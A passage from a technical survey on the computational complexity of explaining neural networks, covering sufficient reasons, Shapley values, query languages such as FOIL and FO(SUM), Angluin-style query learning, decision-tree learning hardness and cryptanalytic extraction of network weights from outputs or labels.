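A global sufficient reason is easier to find but often less useful. For the perceptron in the running example, the only one is the set of all four features, since each matters on some input. Many trained networks likely also have only the full set of features as a global sufficient reason.

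*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the term "global sufficient reason" differently, for a condition that guarantees a given class for every input that meets it. Such a condition can serve as the "if" part of a valid rule. The paper classifies the complexity of global necessary reasons, which are conditions that every input in the class must meet, and lists global sufficient reasons as future work.

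### Averaging over inputs

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings many of these variants into one framework. In each, the task is to find a small set S of features for which some value v(S) reaches a target δ. For an explanation of a single decision, v(S) is the probability in the definition of δ-relevance, and for an explanation of the whole model, it is that probability averaged over all inputs. The framework also covers contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that can change the output if their values change.

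The two versions of v behave differently when S grows. For the perceptron on 1110, fixing x1 = 1 keeps the output at 1 with probability 7/8. If we also fix x4 = 0, the probability falls to 3/4, because x4 can no longer help the sum reach the threshold. Since fixing another feature can lower the probability, a set might fail if we remove any one feature but succeed if we remove two. Removing features one at a time can therefore stop too early.

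Bassan and colleagues prove that the average never falls in this way. In the example, it rises from 25/32 when S contains only x1 to 26/32 when S also contains x4. The values on S divide the inputs into groups. If a share p of a group has output 1, two random members have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Enlarging S splits these groups into smaller ones. This can raise p in some and lower it in others, but it can't reduce the average of p² + (1 − p)², because the graph of that expression curves upwards.

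Removing features one at a time therefore always produces a subset-minimal set in the whole-model version. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the corresponding task for a single input is NP-hard even for trees.

For neural networks, the new method takes polynomial time if it averages over a fixed list of examples instead of all possible inputs. If the features are also independent, a related method finds a contrastive reason whose size is within a factor of about ln|D| of the smallest, where |D| is the number of examples. For a single input, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bound of this kind unless P = NP, even if the list has only one example.

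The restriction to a list is a serious limitation. When there are many features, a few may be enough to tell every listed example apart. Each group then has a single member, which trivially agrees with itself, so v(S) reaches 1 even though the chosen features may not determine what the network does on other inputs.

### Shapley values

Sufficient reasons either include a feature or leave it out. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each feature a number instead. *Verified SHAP* (2026) defines the value of feature i among n features as

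φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S ranges over all sets of the other features. A common choice for v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others vary at random. An equivalent procedure is to fix the features one at a time in a random order and record how much the average output changes when we fix feature i. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

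For the perceptron in the running example on input 1110, with uniformly random inputs, the values are 5/12 for x1, 1/12 for x2, 1/12 for x3 and −1/12 for x4. x2 and x3 have the same value, although their weights are 3 and 2, because swapping them never changes the perceptron's output. The value for x4 is negative because x4 being off made output 1 less likely.

These four values add up to 1/2. Shapley values always add up to the output on x minus the average output over all inputs, which here is 1 − 8/16, so anyone who knows the four values can work out that the perceptron outputs 1 on 8 of the 16 inputs. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting the inputs on which the network outputs 1, for both perceptrons and multilayer networks.

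*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) covers several definitions of v(S) and many kinds of model. Under some of these definitions, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression, and combinations of trees that predict a number. It is intractable for a range of neural networks, and also for classifiers that combine many trees, such as random forests, even if the features are independent.

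A model's last step can thus determine how hard its Shapley values are to compute. If the running perceptron output its weighted sum instead of comparing it with a threshold, the Shapley value of each feature would be its weight times the difference between its value and 1/2. For 1110, the Shapley values would be 2.5, 1.5, 1 and −0.5, and computing them would not require considering combinations of features.

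As with fidelity, the hardness results apply to exact answers. To estimate one Shapley value, we can put the features in a random order, fix those that come before feature i, and draw random values for the rest. We then run the network with and without feature i fixed. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 106,000 such pairs of runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 99% confidence, however large the network is. But the estimate is never certain, and an error of 0.01 can be larger than the value itself when many features each contribute a little.

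*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) analyses which families of neural networks allow exact SHAP values to be computed efficiently, and how far that computation can be parallelised. Another recent paper, *Verified SHAP*, aims to prove bounds on a neural network's exact SHAP values.

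## Can one formal language express every question about a network?

Each question about a network has so far needed its own definition, algorithm and hardness proof. In contrast, people can ask many different questions about a database in one query language, such as SQL. With a table of employees and salaries, they can look up Anne's salary, count the people who earn less than Anne, or check that no two people earn the same, without needing a new program for each question. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) argues for querying trained models in the same way, because people could then adapt their questions as they learn more about a model, instead of choosing from a fixed list of explanations.

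### FOIL, a language for yes/no features

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, introduced a language of this kind called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 1, 0 or undefined (⊥). A partial input is another way of writing a conjunction. For example, 1⊥⊥1 corresponds to "x1 and x4". FOIL has two basic predicates:

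- Pos(x) is true if x has no undefined features and the model outputs 1 on x.
- x ⊆ y is true if y has the same value as x on every feature that x defines.

Queries combine these predicates with AND, OR, NOT, "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). We can define Full(x), which means that x has no undefined features, as ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y). We can then write

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y AND Full(y)) → Pos(y)).

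AllPos is true of x when every way of filling in the undefined features of x gives output 1, which means that "if x, then the output is 1" is a valid rule. For the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, AllPos is true of 1⊥⊥1. It is false of ⊥11⊥, because the sum for 0110 is 5, which is below the threshold.

With AllPos and the matching predicate AllNeg for output 0, we can define sufficient reasons and subset-minimal ones. We can then combine definitions to ask new questions, such as whether the inputs 1110 and 1111 share a sufficient reason. They do, since "x1 and x2" is a sufficient reason for both. Arenas and colleagues also write a query for one simple kind of bias, where two inputs that differ only in protected features, such as gender or age, can get different outputs. If x4 were protected, the perceptron would be biased, because x4 can change its output.

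### The cost of answering FOIL queries

Arenas and colleagues measure the complexity of evaluating a query by holding the query fixed and letting the model grow. Even very short queries can be hard by this measure. For example, the query ∃x Pos(x) is true if at least one input gives output 1, and evaluating it is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers.

That query is easy for decision trees and for ordered decision diagrams, which test the features in the same order on every path. But Arenas and colleagues found another short query that is NP-hard for both. The query is whether we can fill in a partial input so that the output is 1 and stays 1 if we flip any single feature. For the running perceptron, the only input with this property is 1111, so the answer is yes for 1⊥⊥⊥ and no for ⊥⊥⊥0.

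Queries that alternate between "for all" and "there is" can be much harder. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and Sigma-2-p, where each class after NP allows instant answers to questions from the one before. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) that, for every level of this hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level, even on decision trees. These queries are at least as hard on networks, because we can turn a tree into a network with one hidden unit for each leaf that outputs 1.

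The 2021 paper gives two ways to make FOIL queries easier. One is to restrict the queries by allowing "there is" but no "for all" except inside the ready-made predicates Full, AllPos and AllNeg. All such queries take polynomial time on perceptrons, but some are NP-hard on trees and ordered diagrams. Arenas and colleagues proved that, for any class of models, every query of this form is easy if two particular ones are. The first is whether there is a valid rule for output 1 that includes all the conditions in x and contradicts neither y nor z, and the second is the same for output 0. An advantage of having a language is therefore that analysing two queries shows whether infinitely many are all easy.

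The other way is to restrict the models. Every FOIL query takes polynomial time on ordered diagrams that test every feature on every path and have at most k nodes per feature, for a fixed k. For parity, k = 2 is enough for any number of features, but no fixed k works for majority, because its diagrams need more nodes per feature as the number of features grows.

### Limiting the language to what a solver can answer

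FOIL also cannot express some important questions. Arenas and colleagues proved that no FOIL query expresses "y is a smallest sufficient reason for x", even for decision trees. Their proof uses models that output 1 when the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. On the input where every feature is 1, each group is a subset-minimal sufficient reason. The second group is a smallest sufficient reason if p = n but not if p = n + 1. FOIL can compare two sets of features when one contains the other, but it has no general way to compare their sizes. Any fixed query gives the same answer in both cases once the groups are large enough.

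Arenas and colleagues therefore added a predicate that compares how many features two partial inputs define. To keep the cost down, they also restricted the use of "for all" and "there is", which led to three languages for decision trees:

| Language | What queries may contain | Cost on decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | Any nesting of "for all" and "there is" over partial inputs | Hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy |
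| DT-FOIL | Size comparisons, but "for all" and "there is" only over the tree's nodes and leaves | Polynomial time |
| Q-DT-FOIL | Also "for all" or "there is" over partial inputs, but never one inside the other | A fixed number of SAT-solver calls to check an answer |
| OPT-DT-FOIL | DT-FOIL conditions, plus a request for a minimal answer under an order the user defines | A polynomial number of SAT-solver calls to find an answer |

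A SAT (satisfiability) solver can, for example, help us find a smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision on an image with 784 pixels. Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a tree, so whether one exists with at most k pixels is an NP question, which we can translate into a formula for the solver. Finding the smallest k by binary search takes about ten calls.

Q-DT-FOIL can express smallest sufficient reasons, but finding an answer to a query can be harder than checking one. Arenas and colleagues proved that for some queries, a polynomial number of solver calls is not enough to find an answer unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all its levels from some point on are equal. OPT-DT-FOIL avoids this problem by allowing fewer queries. Users can still choose what to minimise, for example by ignoring a feature such as gender when comparing explanations.

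Their program handles only some of the queries, because part of the general algorithm is too slow to use. It answers those queries in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. On 500-leaf trees that classify handwritten digits, it found that adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification, while flipping every pixel in an image of an 8 did not.

*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló et al., 2026) extends this approach to every class of yes/no models for which AllPos and AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time. These include perceptrons and logical circuits in which the inputs to an OR are never true together and the inputs to an AND share no features. They do not include networks with hidden layers, for which checking AllPos is coNP-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for these networks is Sigma-2-p-complete, so no query language makes a polynomial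 number of solver calls enough to find one, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Querying the function or the weights

A query about a network with real-valued inputs can refer to the function the network computes or to its weights. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024; conference version 2025) compares a language of each kind.

In the black-box language, called FO(R, F), variables stand for real numbers, and the symbol F stands for the network's function. The formula

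F(x) > 0.9 AND ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

means that x is an input with output above 0.9 and that no such input is closer to a, where d measures distance. If a is a rejected loan application and an output above 0.9 means approval, x shows the smallest change that would get the loan approved. The propositional and oblique rules discussed earlier are also formulas in this language.

In the white-box language, called FO(SUM), variables stand for the network's units. Formulas can refer to connections, weights and biases, do arithmetic with them, and add up values over a set of units. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the formula

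0 < b(out) + Σ w(x, out) · max(0, w(in, x) · val + b(x))

means that the output on the input val is positive. The sum runs over all hidden units x, w gives the weight of a connection, and b gives the bias of a unit. FO(SUM) resembles SQL, and answering any fixed query in it takes polynomial time.

FO(SUM) can express questions that the black-box language can't, such as which hidden units we could remove without changing the output much. The answer may differ between two networks that compute the same function. FO(SUM) can also express some questions about the function alone that the black-box language can't, such as whether the function's integral from 0 to 1 is zero.

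To see how FO(SUM) computes an integral, take the zigzag block from earlier without its outer max:

N(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

Each hidden unit gives a point where the slope of N can change, equal to minus the unit's bias divided by its input weight. Here the points are 0 and 1/2. The areas under the graph of N from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 are 1/4 each, so the integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. FO(SUM) can add up such areas for any number of hidden units.

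To show that the black-box language can't do this, Grohe and colleagues consider functions that are zero except for upward and downward spikes of equal size. The integral is zero exactly when there are as many upward spikes as downward ones. First-order logic over the real numbers can't compare the sizes of two finite sets, much as FOIL can't compare the sizes of two sufficient reasons.

### Why fixed depth matters

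If network depth is unlimited, FO(SUM) can't express even simple questions about the function a network computes, such as whether the output on input 0 is 0. To evaluate a network, a formula has to spell out the calculation layer by layer, so a formula of fixed length covers only a fixed number of layers.

Grohe and colleagues prove that no FO(SUM) formula can avoid this. They build a network with two long chains of units and put a small network, A, in the middle of the left chain and another, B, in the middle of the right. The whole network computes the same function as whichever small network is in the left chain, so swapping A and B changes its function from A's to B's. An FO(SUM) formula depends only on what the network looks like within a limited distance of each unit. If the chains are long enough, the swap changes nothing within that distance, so the formula gives the same answer before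 and after. A formula that depends only on the function a network computes must therefore give the same answer for A and B. Since A and B can be any two networks with the same number of inputs, the formula gives the same answer for all networks with that number of inputs.

If the number of inputs and the depth are both fixed, however, FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, meaning that the query never multiplies two variables. This is the main theorem of Grohe and colleagues, and it is surprising because black-box variables range over infinitely many real numbers, while FO(SUM) variables range only over the network's units.

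The example N shows why this can work. To find out whether any real input gives an output above 2, we only need to look at two hidden units. N is 0 for every x below 0 and keeps falling after x = 1/2, so its highest value must be at one of the points these units mark. Its values there are 0 and 1, so no input gives an output above 2.

The general proof divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells, along the boundaries of the network's linear pieces and of the query's conditions. Each of the query's basic conditions has the same truth value at every point in a cell. A short list of units identifies each cell, so the proof can replace "there is a real number" with "there is a list of units".

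A network with many layers can have more pieces than there are lists of three units. The zigzag network with 60 units, for example, has 1,048,576 pieces but only 216,000 such lists. Longer lists would be enough for this network, but each further block of three units doubles the number of pieces, so no fixed length is enough for all zigzag networks.

The theorem also implies that checking a propositional or oblique rule takes polynomial time when the network's depth and number of inputs are fixed. This is consistent with the earlier hardness proof, where the number of inputs grows with the number of variables in the formula. The number of cells can grow as the number of units raised to a power that increases with the number of inputs, so the polynomial bound is too large to be useful for an image with hundreds of pixels.

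### Adding recursion

Letting formulas refer to themselves can remove the limit on depth. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) extends FO(SUM) in this way to IFP(SUM), in which a single definition can evaluate a network of any depth. The definition gives the value of each unit in terms of the values of the units that feed into it, starting from the inputs.

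Recursion can also produce numbers too long to write down in polynomial time. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a "scalar" version that restricts multiplication in recursive definitions, so that every query takes polynomial time. They prove that it can express every question about a network's function that can be answered in polynomial time, as long as the weights are not too large after a simplifying step.

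But many black-box questions have no polynomial-time answer unless P = NP. Grohe and colleagues prove that very simple ones are NP-complete even for networks with a single input. This may seem odd, since the hardness proof for rule checking needed one input for each variable. But a deep network can unpack many variables from a single number. For example, if we apply the zigzag block repeatedly to the input 3/8, we get

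3/4, 1/2, 1, 0, 0.

Suppose the first, third and fifth values stand for x1, x2 and x3, and we read values of at least 3/4 as 1 and values of at most 1/4 as 0. The input 3/8 then encodes the assignment (1, 1, 0). Every assignment is encoded by some input, because we can choose the values in between to be at most 1/2, which keeps the values we read out of the gap between 1/4 and 3/4. We feed the values we read into the network from the rule-checking proof, with steeper slopes to match the new cut-offs. The resulting network has one input, and its output is positive for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The query ∃x F(x) > 0 is therefore NP-hard.

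The 2024 paper describes black-box queries on ReLU networks as computable in polynomial time in principle. Unless P = NP, that can be true only for networks of limited depth, and the scalar version of IFP(SUM) can't express all linear black-box queries. Grohe and colleagues leave open whether the unrestricted version can.

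## What can be recovered by feeding a network inputs and reading its outputs?

Suppose a network has 40 yes/no features and outputs 1 on exactly one input. Angluin's lower bound, described earlier, implies that someone who can run the network but cannot see its weights may need 2^40 − 1 runs, about 1.1 trillion, to identify that input. At a million runs per second, that takes nearly 13 days. With 60 features, the same search takes about 36,500 years.

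This limit would hold even if P equaled NP, because the outputs don't contain the information. But it applies only to exact recovery. The rule "the output is always 0" is wrong on just one input in a trillion. Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed to learn such functions approximately grows only linearly with the number of features.

### Learning a DNF from two kinds of query

Equivalence queries can remove the difficulty. If the learner can propose "the output is always 0", the counterexample is the hidden input itself. Angluin describes a general version in which the learner proposes a function that gives, for each input, the majority output of the remaining candidate functions. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates, so N candidates take at most about log2 N queries. For most kinds of function, though, there are far too many candidates to compute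 the majority output.

Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNFs, which never use NOT, needs no such vote. It starts with an empty DNF, which always outputs 0, and makes an equivalence query. Any counterexample is an input on which the network outputs 1 and the proposed DNF outputs 0. The algorithm switches off the features that are on in this input one at a time, leaving a feature off if the network still outputs 1. The features that remain on form a new term.

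For the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, one possible course of the algorithm is:

| Counterexample | Runs of the network | New term |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 0111 gives 1; 0011, 0101 and 0110 give 0 | x2 and x3 and x4 |
| 1101 | 0101 gives 0; 1001 gives 1; 1000 gives 0 | x1 and x4 |
| 1110 | 0110 gives 0; 1010 gives 1; 1000 gives 0 | x1 and x3 |
| 1100 | 0100 and 1000 give 0 | x1 and x2 |

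A fifth equivalence query confirms the DNF, after 12 membership queries in total. In general, learning a monotone DNF with m terms over n features takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 30 features and 100 terms, that is at most 101 equivalence queries and 3,000 membership queries, whereas the algorithm of Lehmann and colleagues may have to try all 2^30 inputs.

The algorithm relies on monotonicity when it shortens a term. Running the network once with only the term's features on shows whether the term is valid, because switching on more features can't turn the output off. If the function might not be monotone, checking the term requires considering every setting of the other features.

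How quickly a learner finds the right rule can also depend on whether equivalence queries return counterexamples. Angluin considers DNFs over n pairs of features, with one term for each pair and one extra term that contains one feature from every pair. With 20 pairs, there are 2^20 possible extra terms, and a learner whose equivalence queries return only yes or no may need 1,048,575 queries to find the right one. With counterexamples, the learner can propose the DNF without the extra term, and the counterexample will have exactly that term's features switched on.

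Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. In *Learning Monotone DNF with an Incomplete Membership Oracle*, Angluin and Slonim report that learning monotone DNFs this way takes exponential time. Their algorithm finds the exact DNF even if half of its membership queries are expected to go unanswered, and the expected number of queries is proportional to mn².

A DNF that uses NOT is easier to learn if its terms are short. Angluin's method for this case starts with every possible term of at most k conditions. Each counterexample is an input on which the network outputs 0, so the learner deletes every term that is true for that input. With 30 features and k = 3, the learner starts with 34,281 terms, and each counterexample removes at least one. The method makes no membership queries, but it may need thousands of equivalence queries.

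### Replacing equivalence queries with samples

Answering an equivalence query about an arbitrary network is coNP-hard, because even checking the proposed rule "the output is always 0" is coNP-hard.

Monotone networks have this problem too. Given a graph and a number k, we can build a monotone network with one feature per vertex that outputs 1 if both ends of some edge are on or if at least k features are on. It needs one hidden unit per edge and one more to check whether at least k features are on. If the proposed DNF has one term per edge, it is correct exactly when every set of k vertices contains both ends of some edge, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Angluin's algorithm makes few queries about a monotone network, but some of them may therefore be very hard to answer.

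A solver can answer equivalence queries for small enough networks. In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi used a satisfiability solver this way to extract binary decision diagrams from networks with two-valued weights and activations. The solver needs the network's weights, so this is not black-box extraction.

Without the weights, the usual substitute is random sampling. To keep the total chance of wrongly accepting a DNF below δ, Angluin's method makes the samples larger as the learner proceeds. For the i-th equivalence query, it is enough to draw

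q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

inputs, where ε is the acceptable share of errors. With ε and δ both at 1%, the first query takes 530 inputs and the 101st takes 7,462. All 101 queries for the 100-term DNF take about 404,000 runs, far more than the 3,000 membership queries.

For a monotone network, the DNF learned by this method can output 0 where the network outputs 1, but never the reverse, because the learner has checked every term exactly. The missing terms may still matter, because the error limit applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and a rule that is rare in the sample might apply often on inputs drawn differently.

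### Two extraction methods in practice

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN grows a decision tree to approximate a network's function rather than recover it exactly. When a tree is grown from a fixed set of examples, few of them reach its lower parts. If 1,000 examples split evenly at each test, only about eight are left after seven tests. TREPAN can create more inputs that satisfy the conditions on a path and label them by running the network. It first extends the tree where doing so could most improve fidelity, and its tests can be M-of-N conditions.

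Craven and Shavlik report that the trees agreed closely with their networks while remaining comprehensible, and that the method scales well to large networks. But a greedy method like this is not guaranteed to find an exact tree, even when a small one exists. Consider a network that computes the parity of two of its features and ignores the others. An exact tree needs only four leaves, but on uniformly random inputs, testing any single feature leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. No first test shows any benefit, so the method has no basis for choosing the two features that matter.

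*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) stayed closer to Angluin's model. It extracted Horn rules, which have conditions without NOT and at most one conclusion, such as "if horse and wings, then pegasus". The network outputs 1 when an input is consistent with a set of such rules, and 0 when the input breaks one.

Their algorithm adapts one that Frazier and Pitt published in 1993. Suppose the network outputs 0 when horse, wings and brown are on and pegasus is off, and also when horse, wings and white are on. The algorithm keeps on only the features that are on in both inputs and runs the network again. If the output is still 0, horse and wings become the conditions of a rule. The algorithm then uses membership queries to find which conclusions follow from those conditions. Features can also be marked as unknown, so the learner doesn't have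 to choose values for features that are irrelevant to a question.

The experiment used records of 165 liver cancer patients, with 49 features each and about 10% of the values missing. Persia and Ozaki split each numerical feature into low, middle and high, which gave 102 yes/no variables including the outcome. They doubled these to 204 so the rules could express negated conditions. They turned the records into a set of target rules, labelled random inputs by those rules, and trained networks on 200 examples of each label. The best of 4,080 configurations had five hidden layers and an accuracy of 96%.

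After at most 100 equivalence queries, each simulated by sampling, the rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random test inputs. The rules disagreed with the target on 9.2%, and the network disagreed with it on 6.0%. A decision tree extracted for comparison was slightly closer to the target, disagreeing on 8.4%, but it took about 120 hours to extract, compared with about 60 for the rules.

These results are hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. The network output 0 on relatively few random inputs, so a rule set that always output 1 might also have had a low error rate, but Persia and Ozaki don't report that rate. Twenty of the extracted rules appeared in the target, but each had around 40 variables in its conditions, which makes them hard to read. The network had also learned from labels generated by Horn rules, which made it a favourable case for the method.

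The sample-size formula that Persia and Ozaki cite would have required around 2^204 inputs per query, so they used far fewer. That formula covers learners that choose from all possible rule sets after seeing the sample. Angluin's test draws new inputs after the learner proposes each rule set, so its sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible rule sets. But when a network rarely outputs 0, even an empty rule set can pass that test, and Persia and Ozaki found that small samples often produced few rules or none.

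### Networks that conceal their function

Allowing a small share of errors removes the need to find every exceptional input, and it means a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn any small network. For example, at most 2^10,000 networks can be written down in 10,000 bits. With about 694,000 random examples, we can be 99% confident that any of these networks that fits all the examples has an error of at most 1%. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to find such a network.

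Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) gave evidence that no efficient method can do this in general, even if it chooses its own inputs. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Some of these systems are designed to be secure even if an attacker can have chosen messages decrypted before trying to decrypt a new one.

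Suppose a network contains a secret key and uses it to decrypt one-bit messages. A membership query to the network is then a request to decrypt. The attacker can also produce any number of correctly labelled examples by encrypting random bits with the public key. A learner that then predicted the network's output on a new encrypted bit with 75% accuracy would break the encryption, because guessing is right only half the time.

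Angluin and Kharitonov show that threshold networks with a fixed number of layers can do the decryption. No efficient algorithm can therefore learn such networks if any one of three problems is hard. These problems include inverting the RSA encryption system and factoring certain large numbers. The result holds whatever form the rules take, because the learner may use any method of prediction. Prediction is trivial for someone who can read the weights, because they can run a copy of the network on the new message.

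The evidence is weaker for DNFs. Angluin and Kharitonov attach a digital signature to each input and make the function output 0 whenever the signature is invalid. A learner that can't forge signatures gets 0 for every query except those on signed examples it has already seen. So if suitable one-way functions exist, either DNFs are learnable without membership queries, at least for functions and input distributions of limited complexity, or they aren't learnable even with them.

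### Networks without overlap

How hard a function is to learn can depend heavily on how often it uses each variable. Formulas that use each variable only once can be learned from examples and membership queries, but Angluin and Kharitonov proved that formulas that may use each variable up to three times are as hard to learn as Boolean formulas in general.

The proof replaces each occurrence of a variable with a separate copy. It then adds a check that makes the formula output 0 on any input where copies of the same variable differ, so the learner gains nothing from trying such inputs. Each copy appears once in the original formula and twice in the check.

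In 1994, Hancock, Golea and Marchand gave a polynomial-time algorithm for approximately learning a corresponding class of threshold networks from random examples and membership queries. In these non-overlapping perceptron networks, each feature and each hidden unit feeds into only one other unit, so the connections form a tree. For any such network, the algorithm finds both a suitable arrangement of units and suitable weights.

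Few trained networks have this form, since in an ordinary layer each feature feeds into many units. The restriction also limits what a network can compute. Each feature affects the output along a single path, so switching it on can push the output in only one direction. Such a network therefore cannot compute parity, even on two features.

### Finding a small tree

Someone who wants a readable decision tree may accept a few errors as long as the tree is small. Suppose some tree with s leaves computes the function exactly, and the examples can come from any distribution. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* that it is then NP-hard to find a tree with at most s leaves whose error rate is below a certain constant, even if the learner can make membership queries.

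Earlier hardness proofs covered only learners that receive random examples. Those proofs encode the solution to a hard problem in the function itself, for example as an OR of the features in a smallest set cover. A learner with membership queries can find these features by switching on one at a time, but the reduction could answer those queries only if the hard problem were already solved.

Koch and colleagues instead start from the vertex cover problem and define a function from the graph's edges. The function outputs 1 when exactly two features are on and they are the ends of an edge. It is easy to evaluate, but the size of its smallest tree depends on the size of the smallest vertex cover, because testing the points of a cover first helps keep the tree small.

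The first version of this function doesn't separate large covers from small ones sharply enough. If the graph has n points, m edges and a smallest cover of size k, the smallest tree has between k + m and k + m + mn leaves. Koch and colleagues therefore add ℓ further blocks of n features, which changes the bounds to

(ℓ + 1)(k + m) and (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn.

For example, suppose two graphs each have four points and three edges. In the first, all the edges meet at one point, so k = 1. In the second, they form a path, so k = 2. With ℓ = 12, the function for the first graph has a tree with at most 64 leaves, while every tree for the second graph's function has at least 65, so the size of the smallest tree distinguishes the two graphs.

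The proof covers trees that make some errors by using a small set of inputs that alone forces any correct tree to be large, and a distribution that concentrates on such inputs. The choice of distribution matters because, when all inputs are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan learns small trees from queries in almost polynomial time.

A slightly larger tree would often be good enough, but finding one can also be hard. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, for any constant C, finding a tree with at most C times the minimum number of leaves is NP-hard, although the permitted error rate depends on C. The proof first establishes a small gap in tree size, then combines r independent copies of the function by parity, which raises the gap to the power r. If the original gap were a factor of 1.01, 70 copies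 would raise it to a factor of about 2.

The fastest algorithm Koch and colleagues cite for learning somewhat larger trees dates from 1989. It takes about n^(log s) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, and the tree it produces may be about that large.

Access to the weights doesn't avoid these results. Koch and colleagues point out that their 2023 theorem holds even if the learner receives a full description of the function, such as a larger decision tree. The encryption result is an exception, because it concerns a function that is easy to predict once its description is known.

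### How bends reveal weights

Querying a ReLU network with real-valued inputs and outputs may reveal the weights themselves. A ReLU unit switches between inactive and active where its weighted sum is 0. The network's output bends there, because the unit begins or stops contributing to the slope.

Consider a network with two inputs that computes

N(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 2) + 2·max(0, x1 − x2 − 1).

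As x1 increases with x2 held at 0, the output stays at 0 until x1 = 1, then rises with slope 2 until x1 = 2 and with slope 3 after that. Each hidden unit produces one of the two bends, at (1, 0) and (2, 0).

To identify the unit that causes the bend at (2, 0), we measure the slopes in both input directions on each side of the bend. The slopes are (2, −2) just before the bend and (3, 0) just after it. The difference is (1, 2), so the unit's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Its weighted sum is 0 at (2, 0), which gives x1 + 2·x2 − 2. We identify the other unit in the same way from the bend at (1, 0), where the slopes change from (0, 0) to (2, −2). For a network with n inputs, measuring each set of slopes takes n + 1 runs.

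The outputs don't determine every detail of the weights. The second unit could compute max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 2) and have an output weight of 1 without changing the network's function. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function either. Recovering the weights therefore means finding a network that is the same as the original apart from such changes.

A bend also doesn't show on which side the unit is active. For any z, max(0, z) and max(0, −z) + z are equal, so the change in slope is the same for both orientations. In the example, both units must be inactive where the output is flat, which determines their orientations. In a deep network, the orientations affect what the next layer receives, and trying every combination for a layer of 256 units would take 2^256 trials.

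Deeper units are also harder to locate. The boundary where a unit in the first hidden layer switches is straight, but a later unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. In 2020, Rolnick and Kording used these bends to identify a unit's layer and recover its weights. Their method assumes that the relevant boundaries cross and that the search can find the crossings.

### Which networks can be copied

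Several later results give polynomial-time recovery under further conditions. Daniely and Granot proved that queries are enough to recover networks with one hidden layer if the weights avoid certain exact coincidences. They proved the same for many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer is smaller than both the input layer and the second hidden layer.

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for determining the orientations in deeper networks. They demonstrated it on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units each, and more than a million parameters. The method assumes the attacker sees exact numerical outputs.

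Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed this requirement in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Their attack uses only the class that the network assigns to each input, such as "dog" or "car". They recovered nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers.

An attacker can recover weights from labels because the boundary between two classes also bends where a hidden unit switches. Suppose the example network N outputs "yes" when its value is at least 1 and "no" otherwise. The boundary then has three straight pieces, with corners at (5/3, 1/6) and (5/3, 2/3). The first corner lies on the line x1 + 2·x2 = 2, where one hidden unit switches, and the second lies on x1 − x2 = 1, where the other does. An attacker can find points on the boundary by taking one input with each label and repeatedly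 halving the distance between them.

A single corner doesn't determine a unit's whole switching boundary, so the attack has to group corners that belong to the same unit. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow calculation for this step and reports a speedup of several orders of magnitude. Its experiments covered fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) concerns another common assumption, that the attacker already knows how many layers and units the network has.

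Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue against an earlier claim and conclude that extracting a network from labels alone does not always take polynomial time. The difficulty comes from units that are active on almost every input. Such a unit still affects the output, and the attack may be unable to continue without its weights. The direct way to find those weights is to observe the unit switching off, but this becomes exponentially harder as depth increases.

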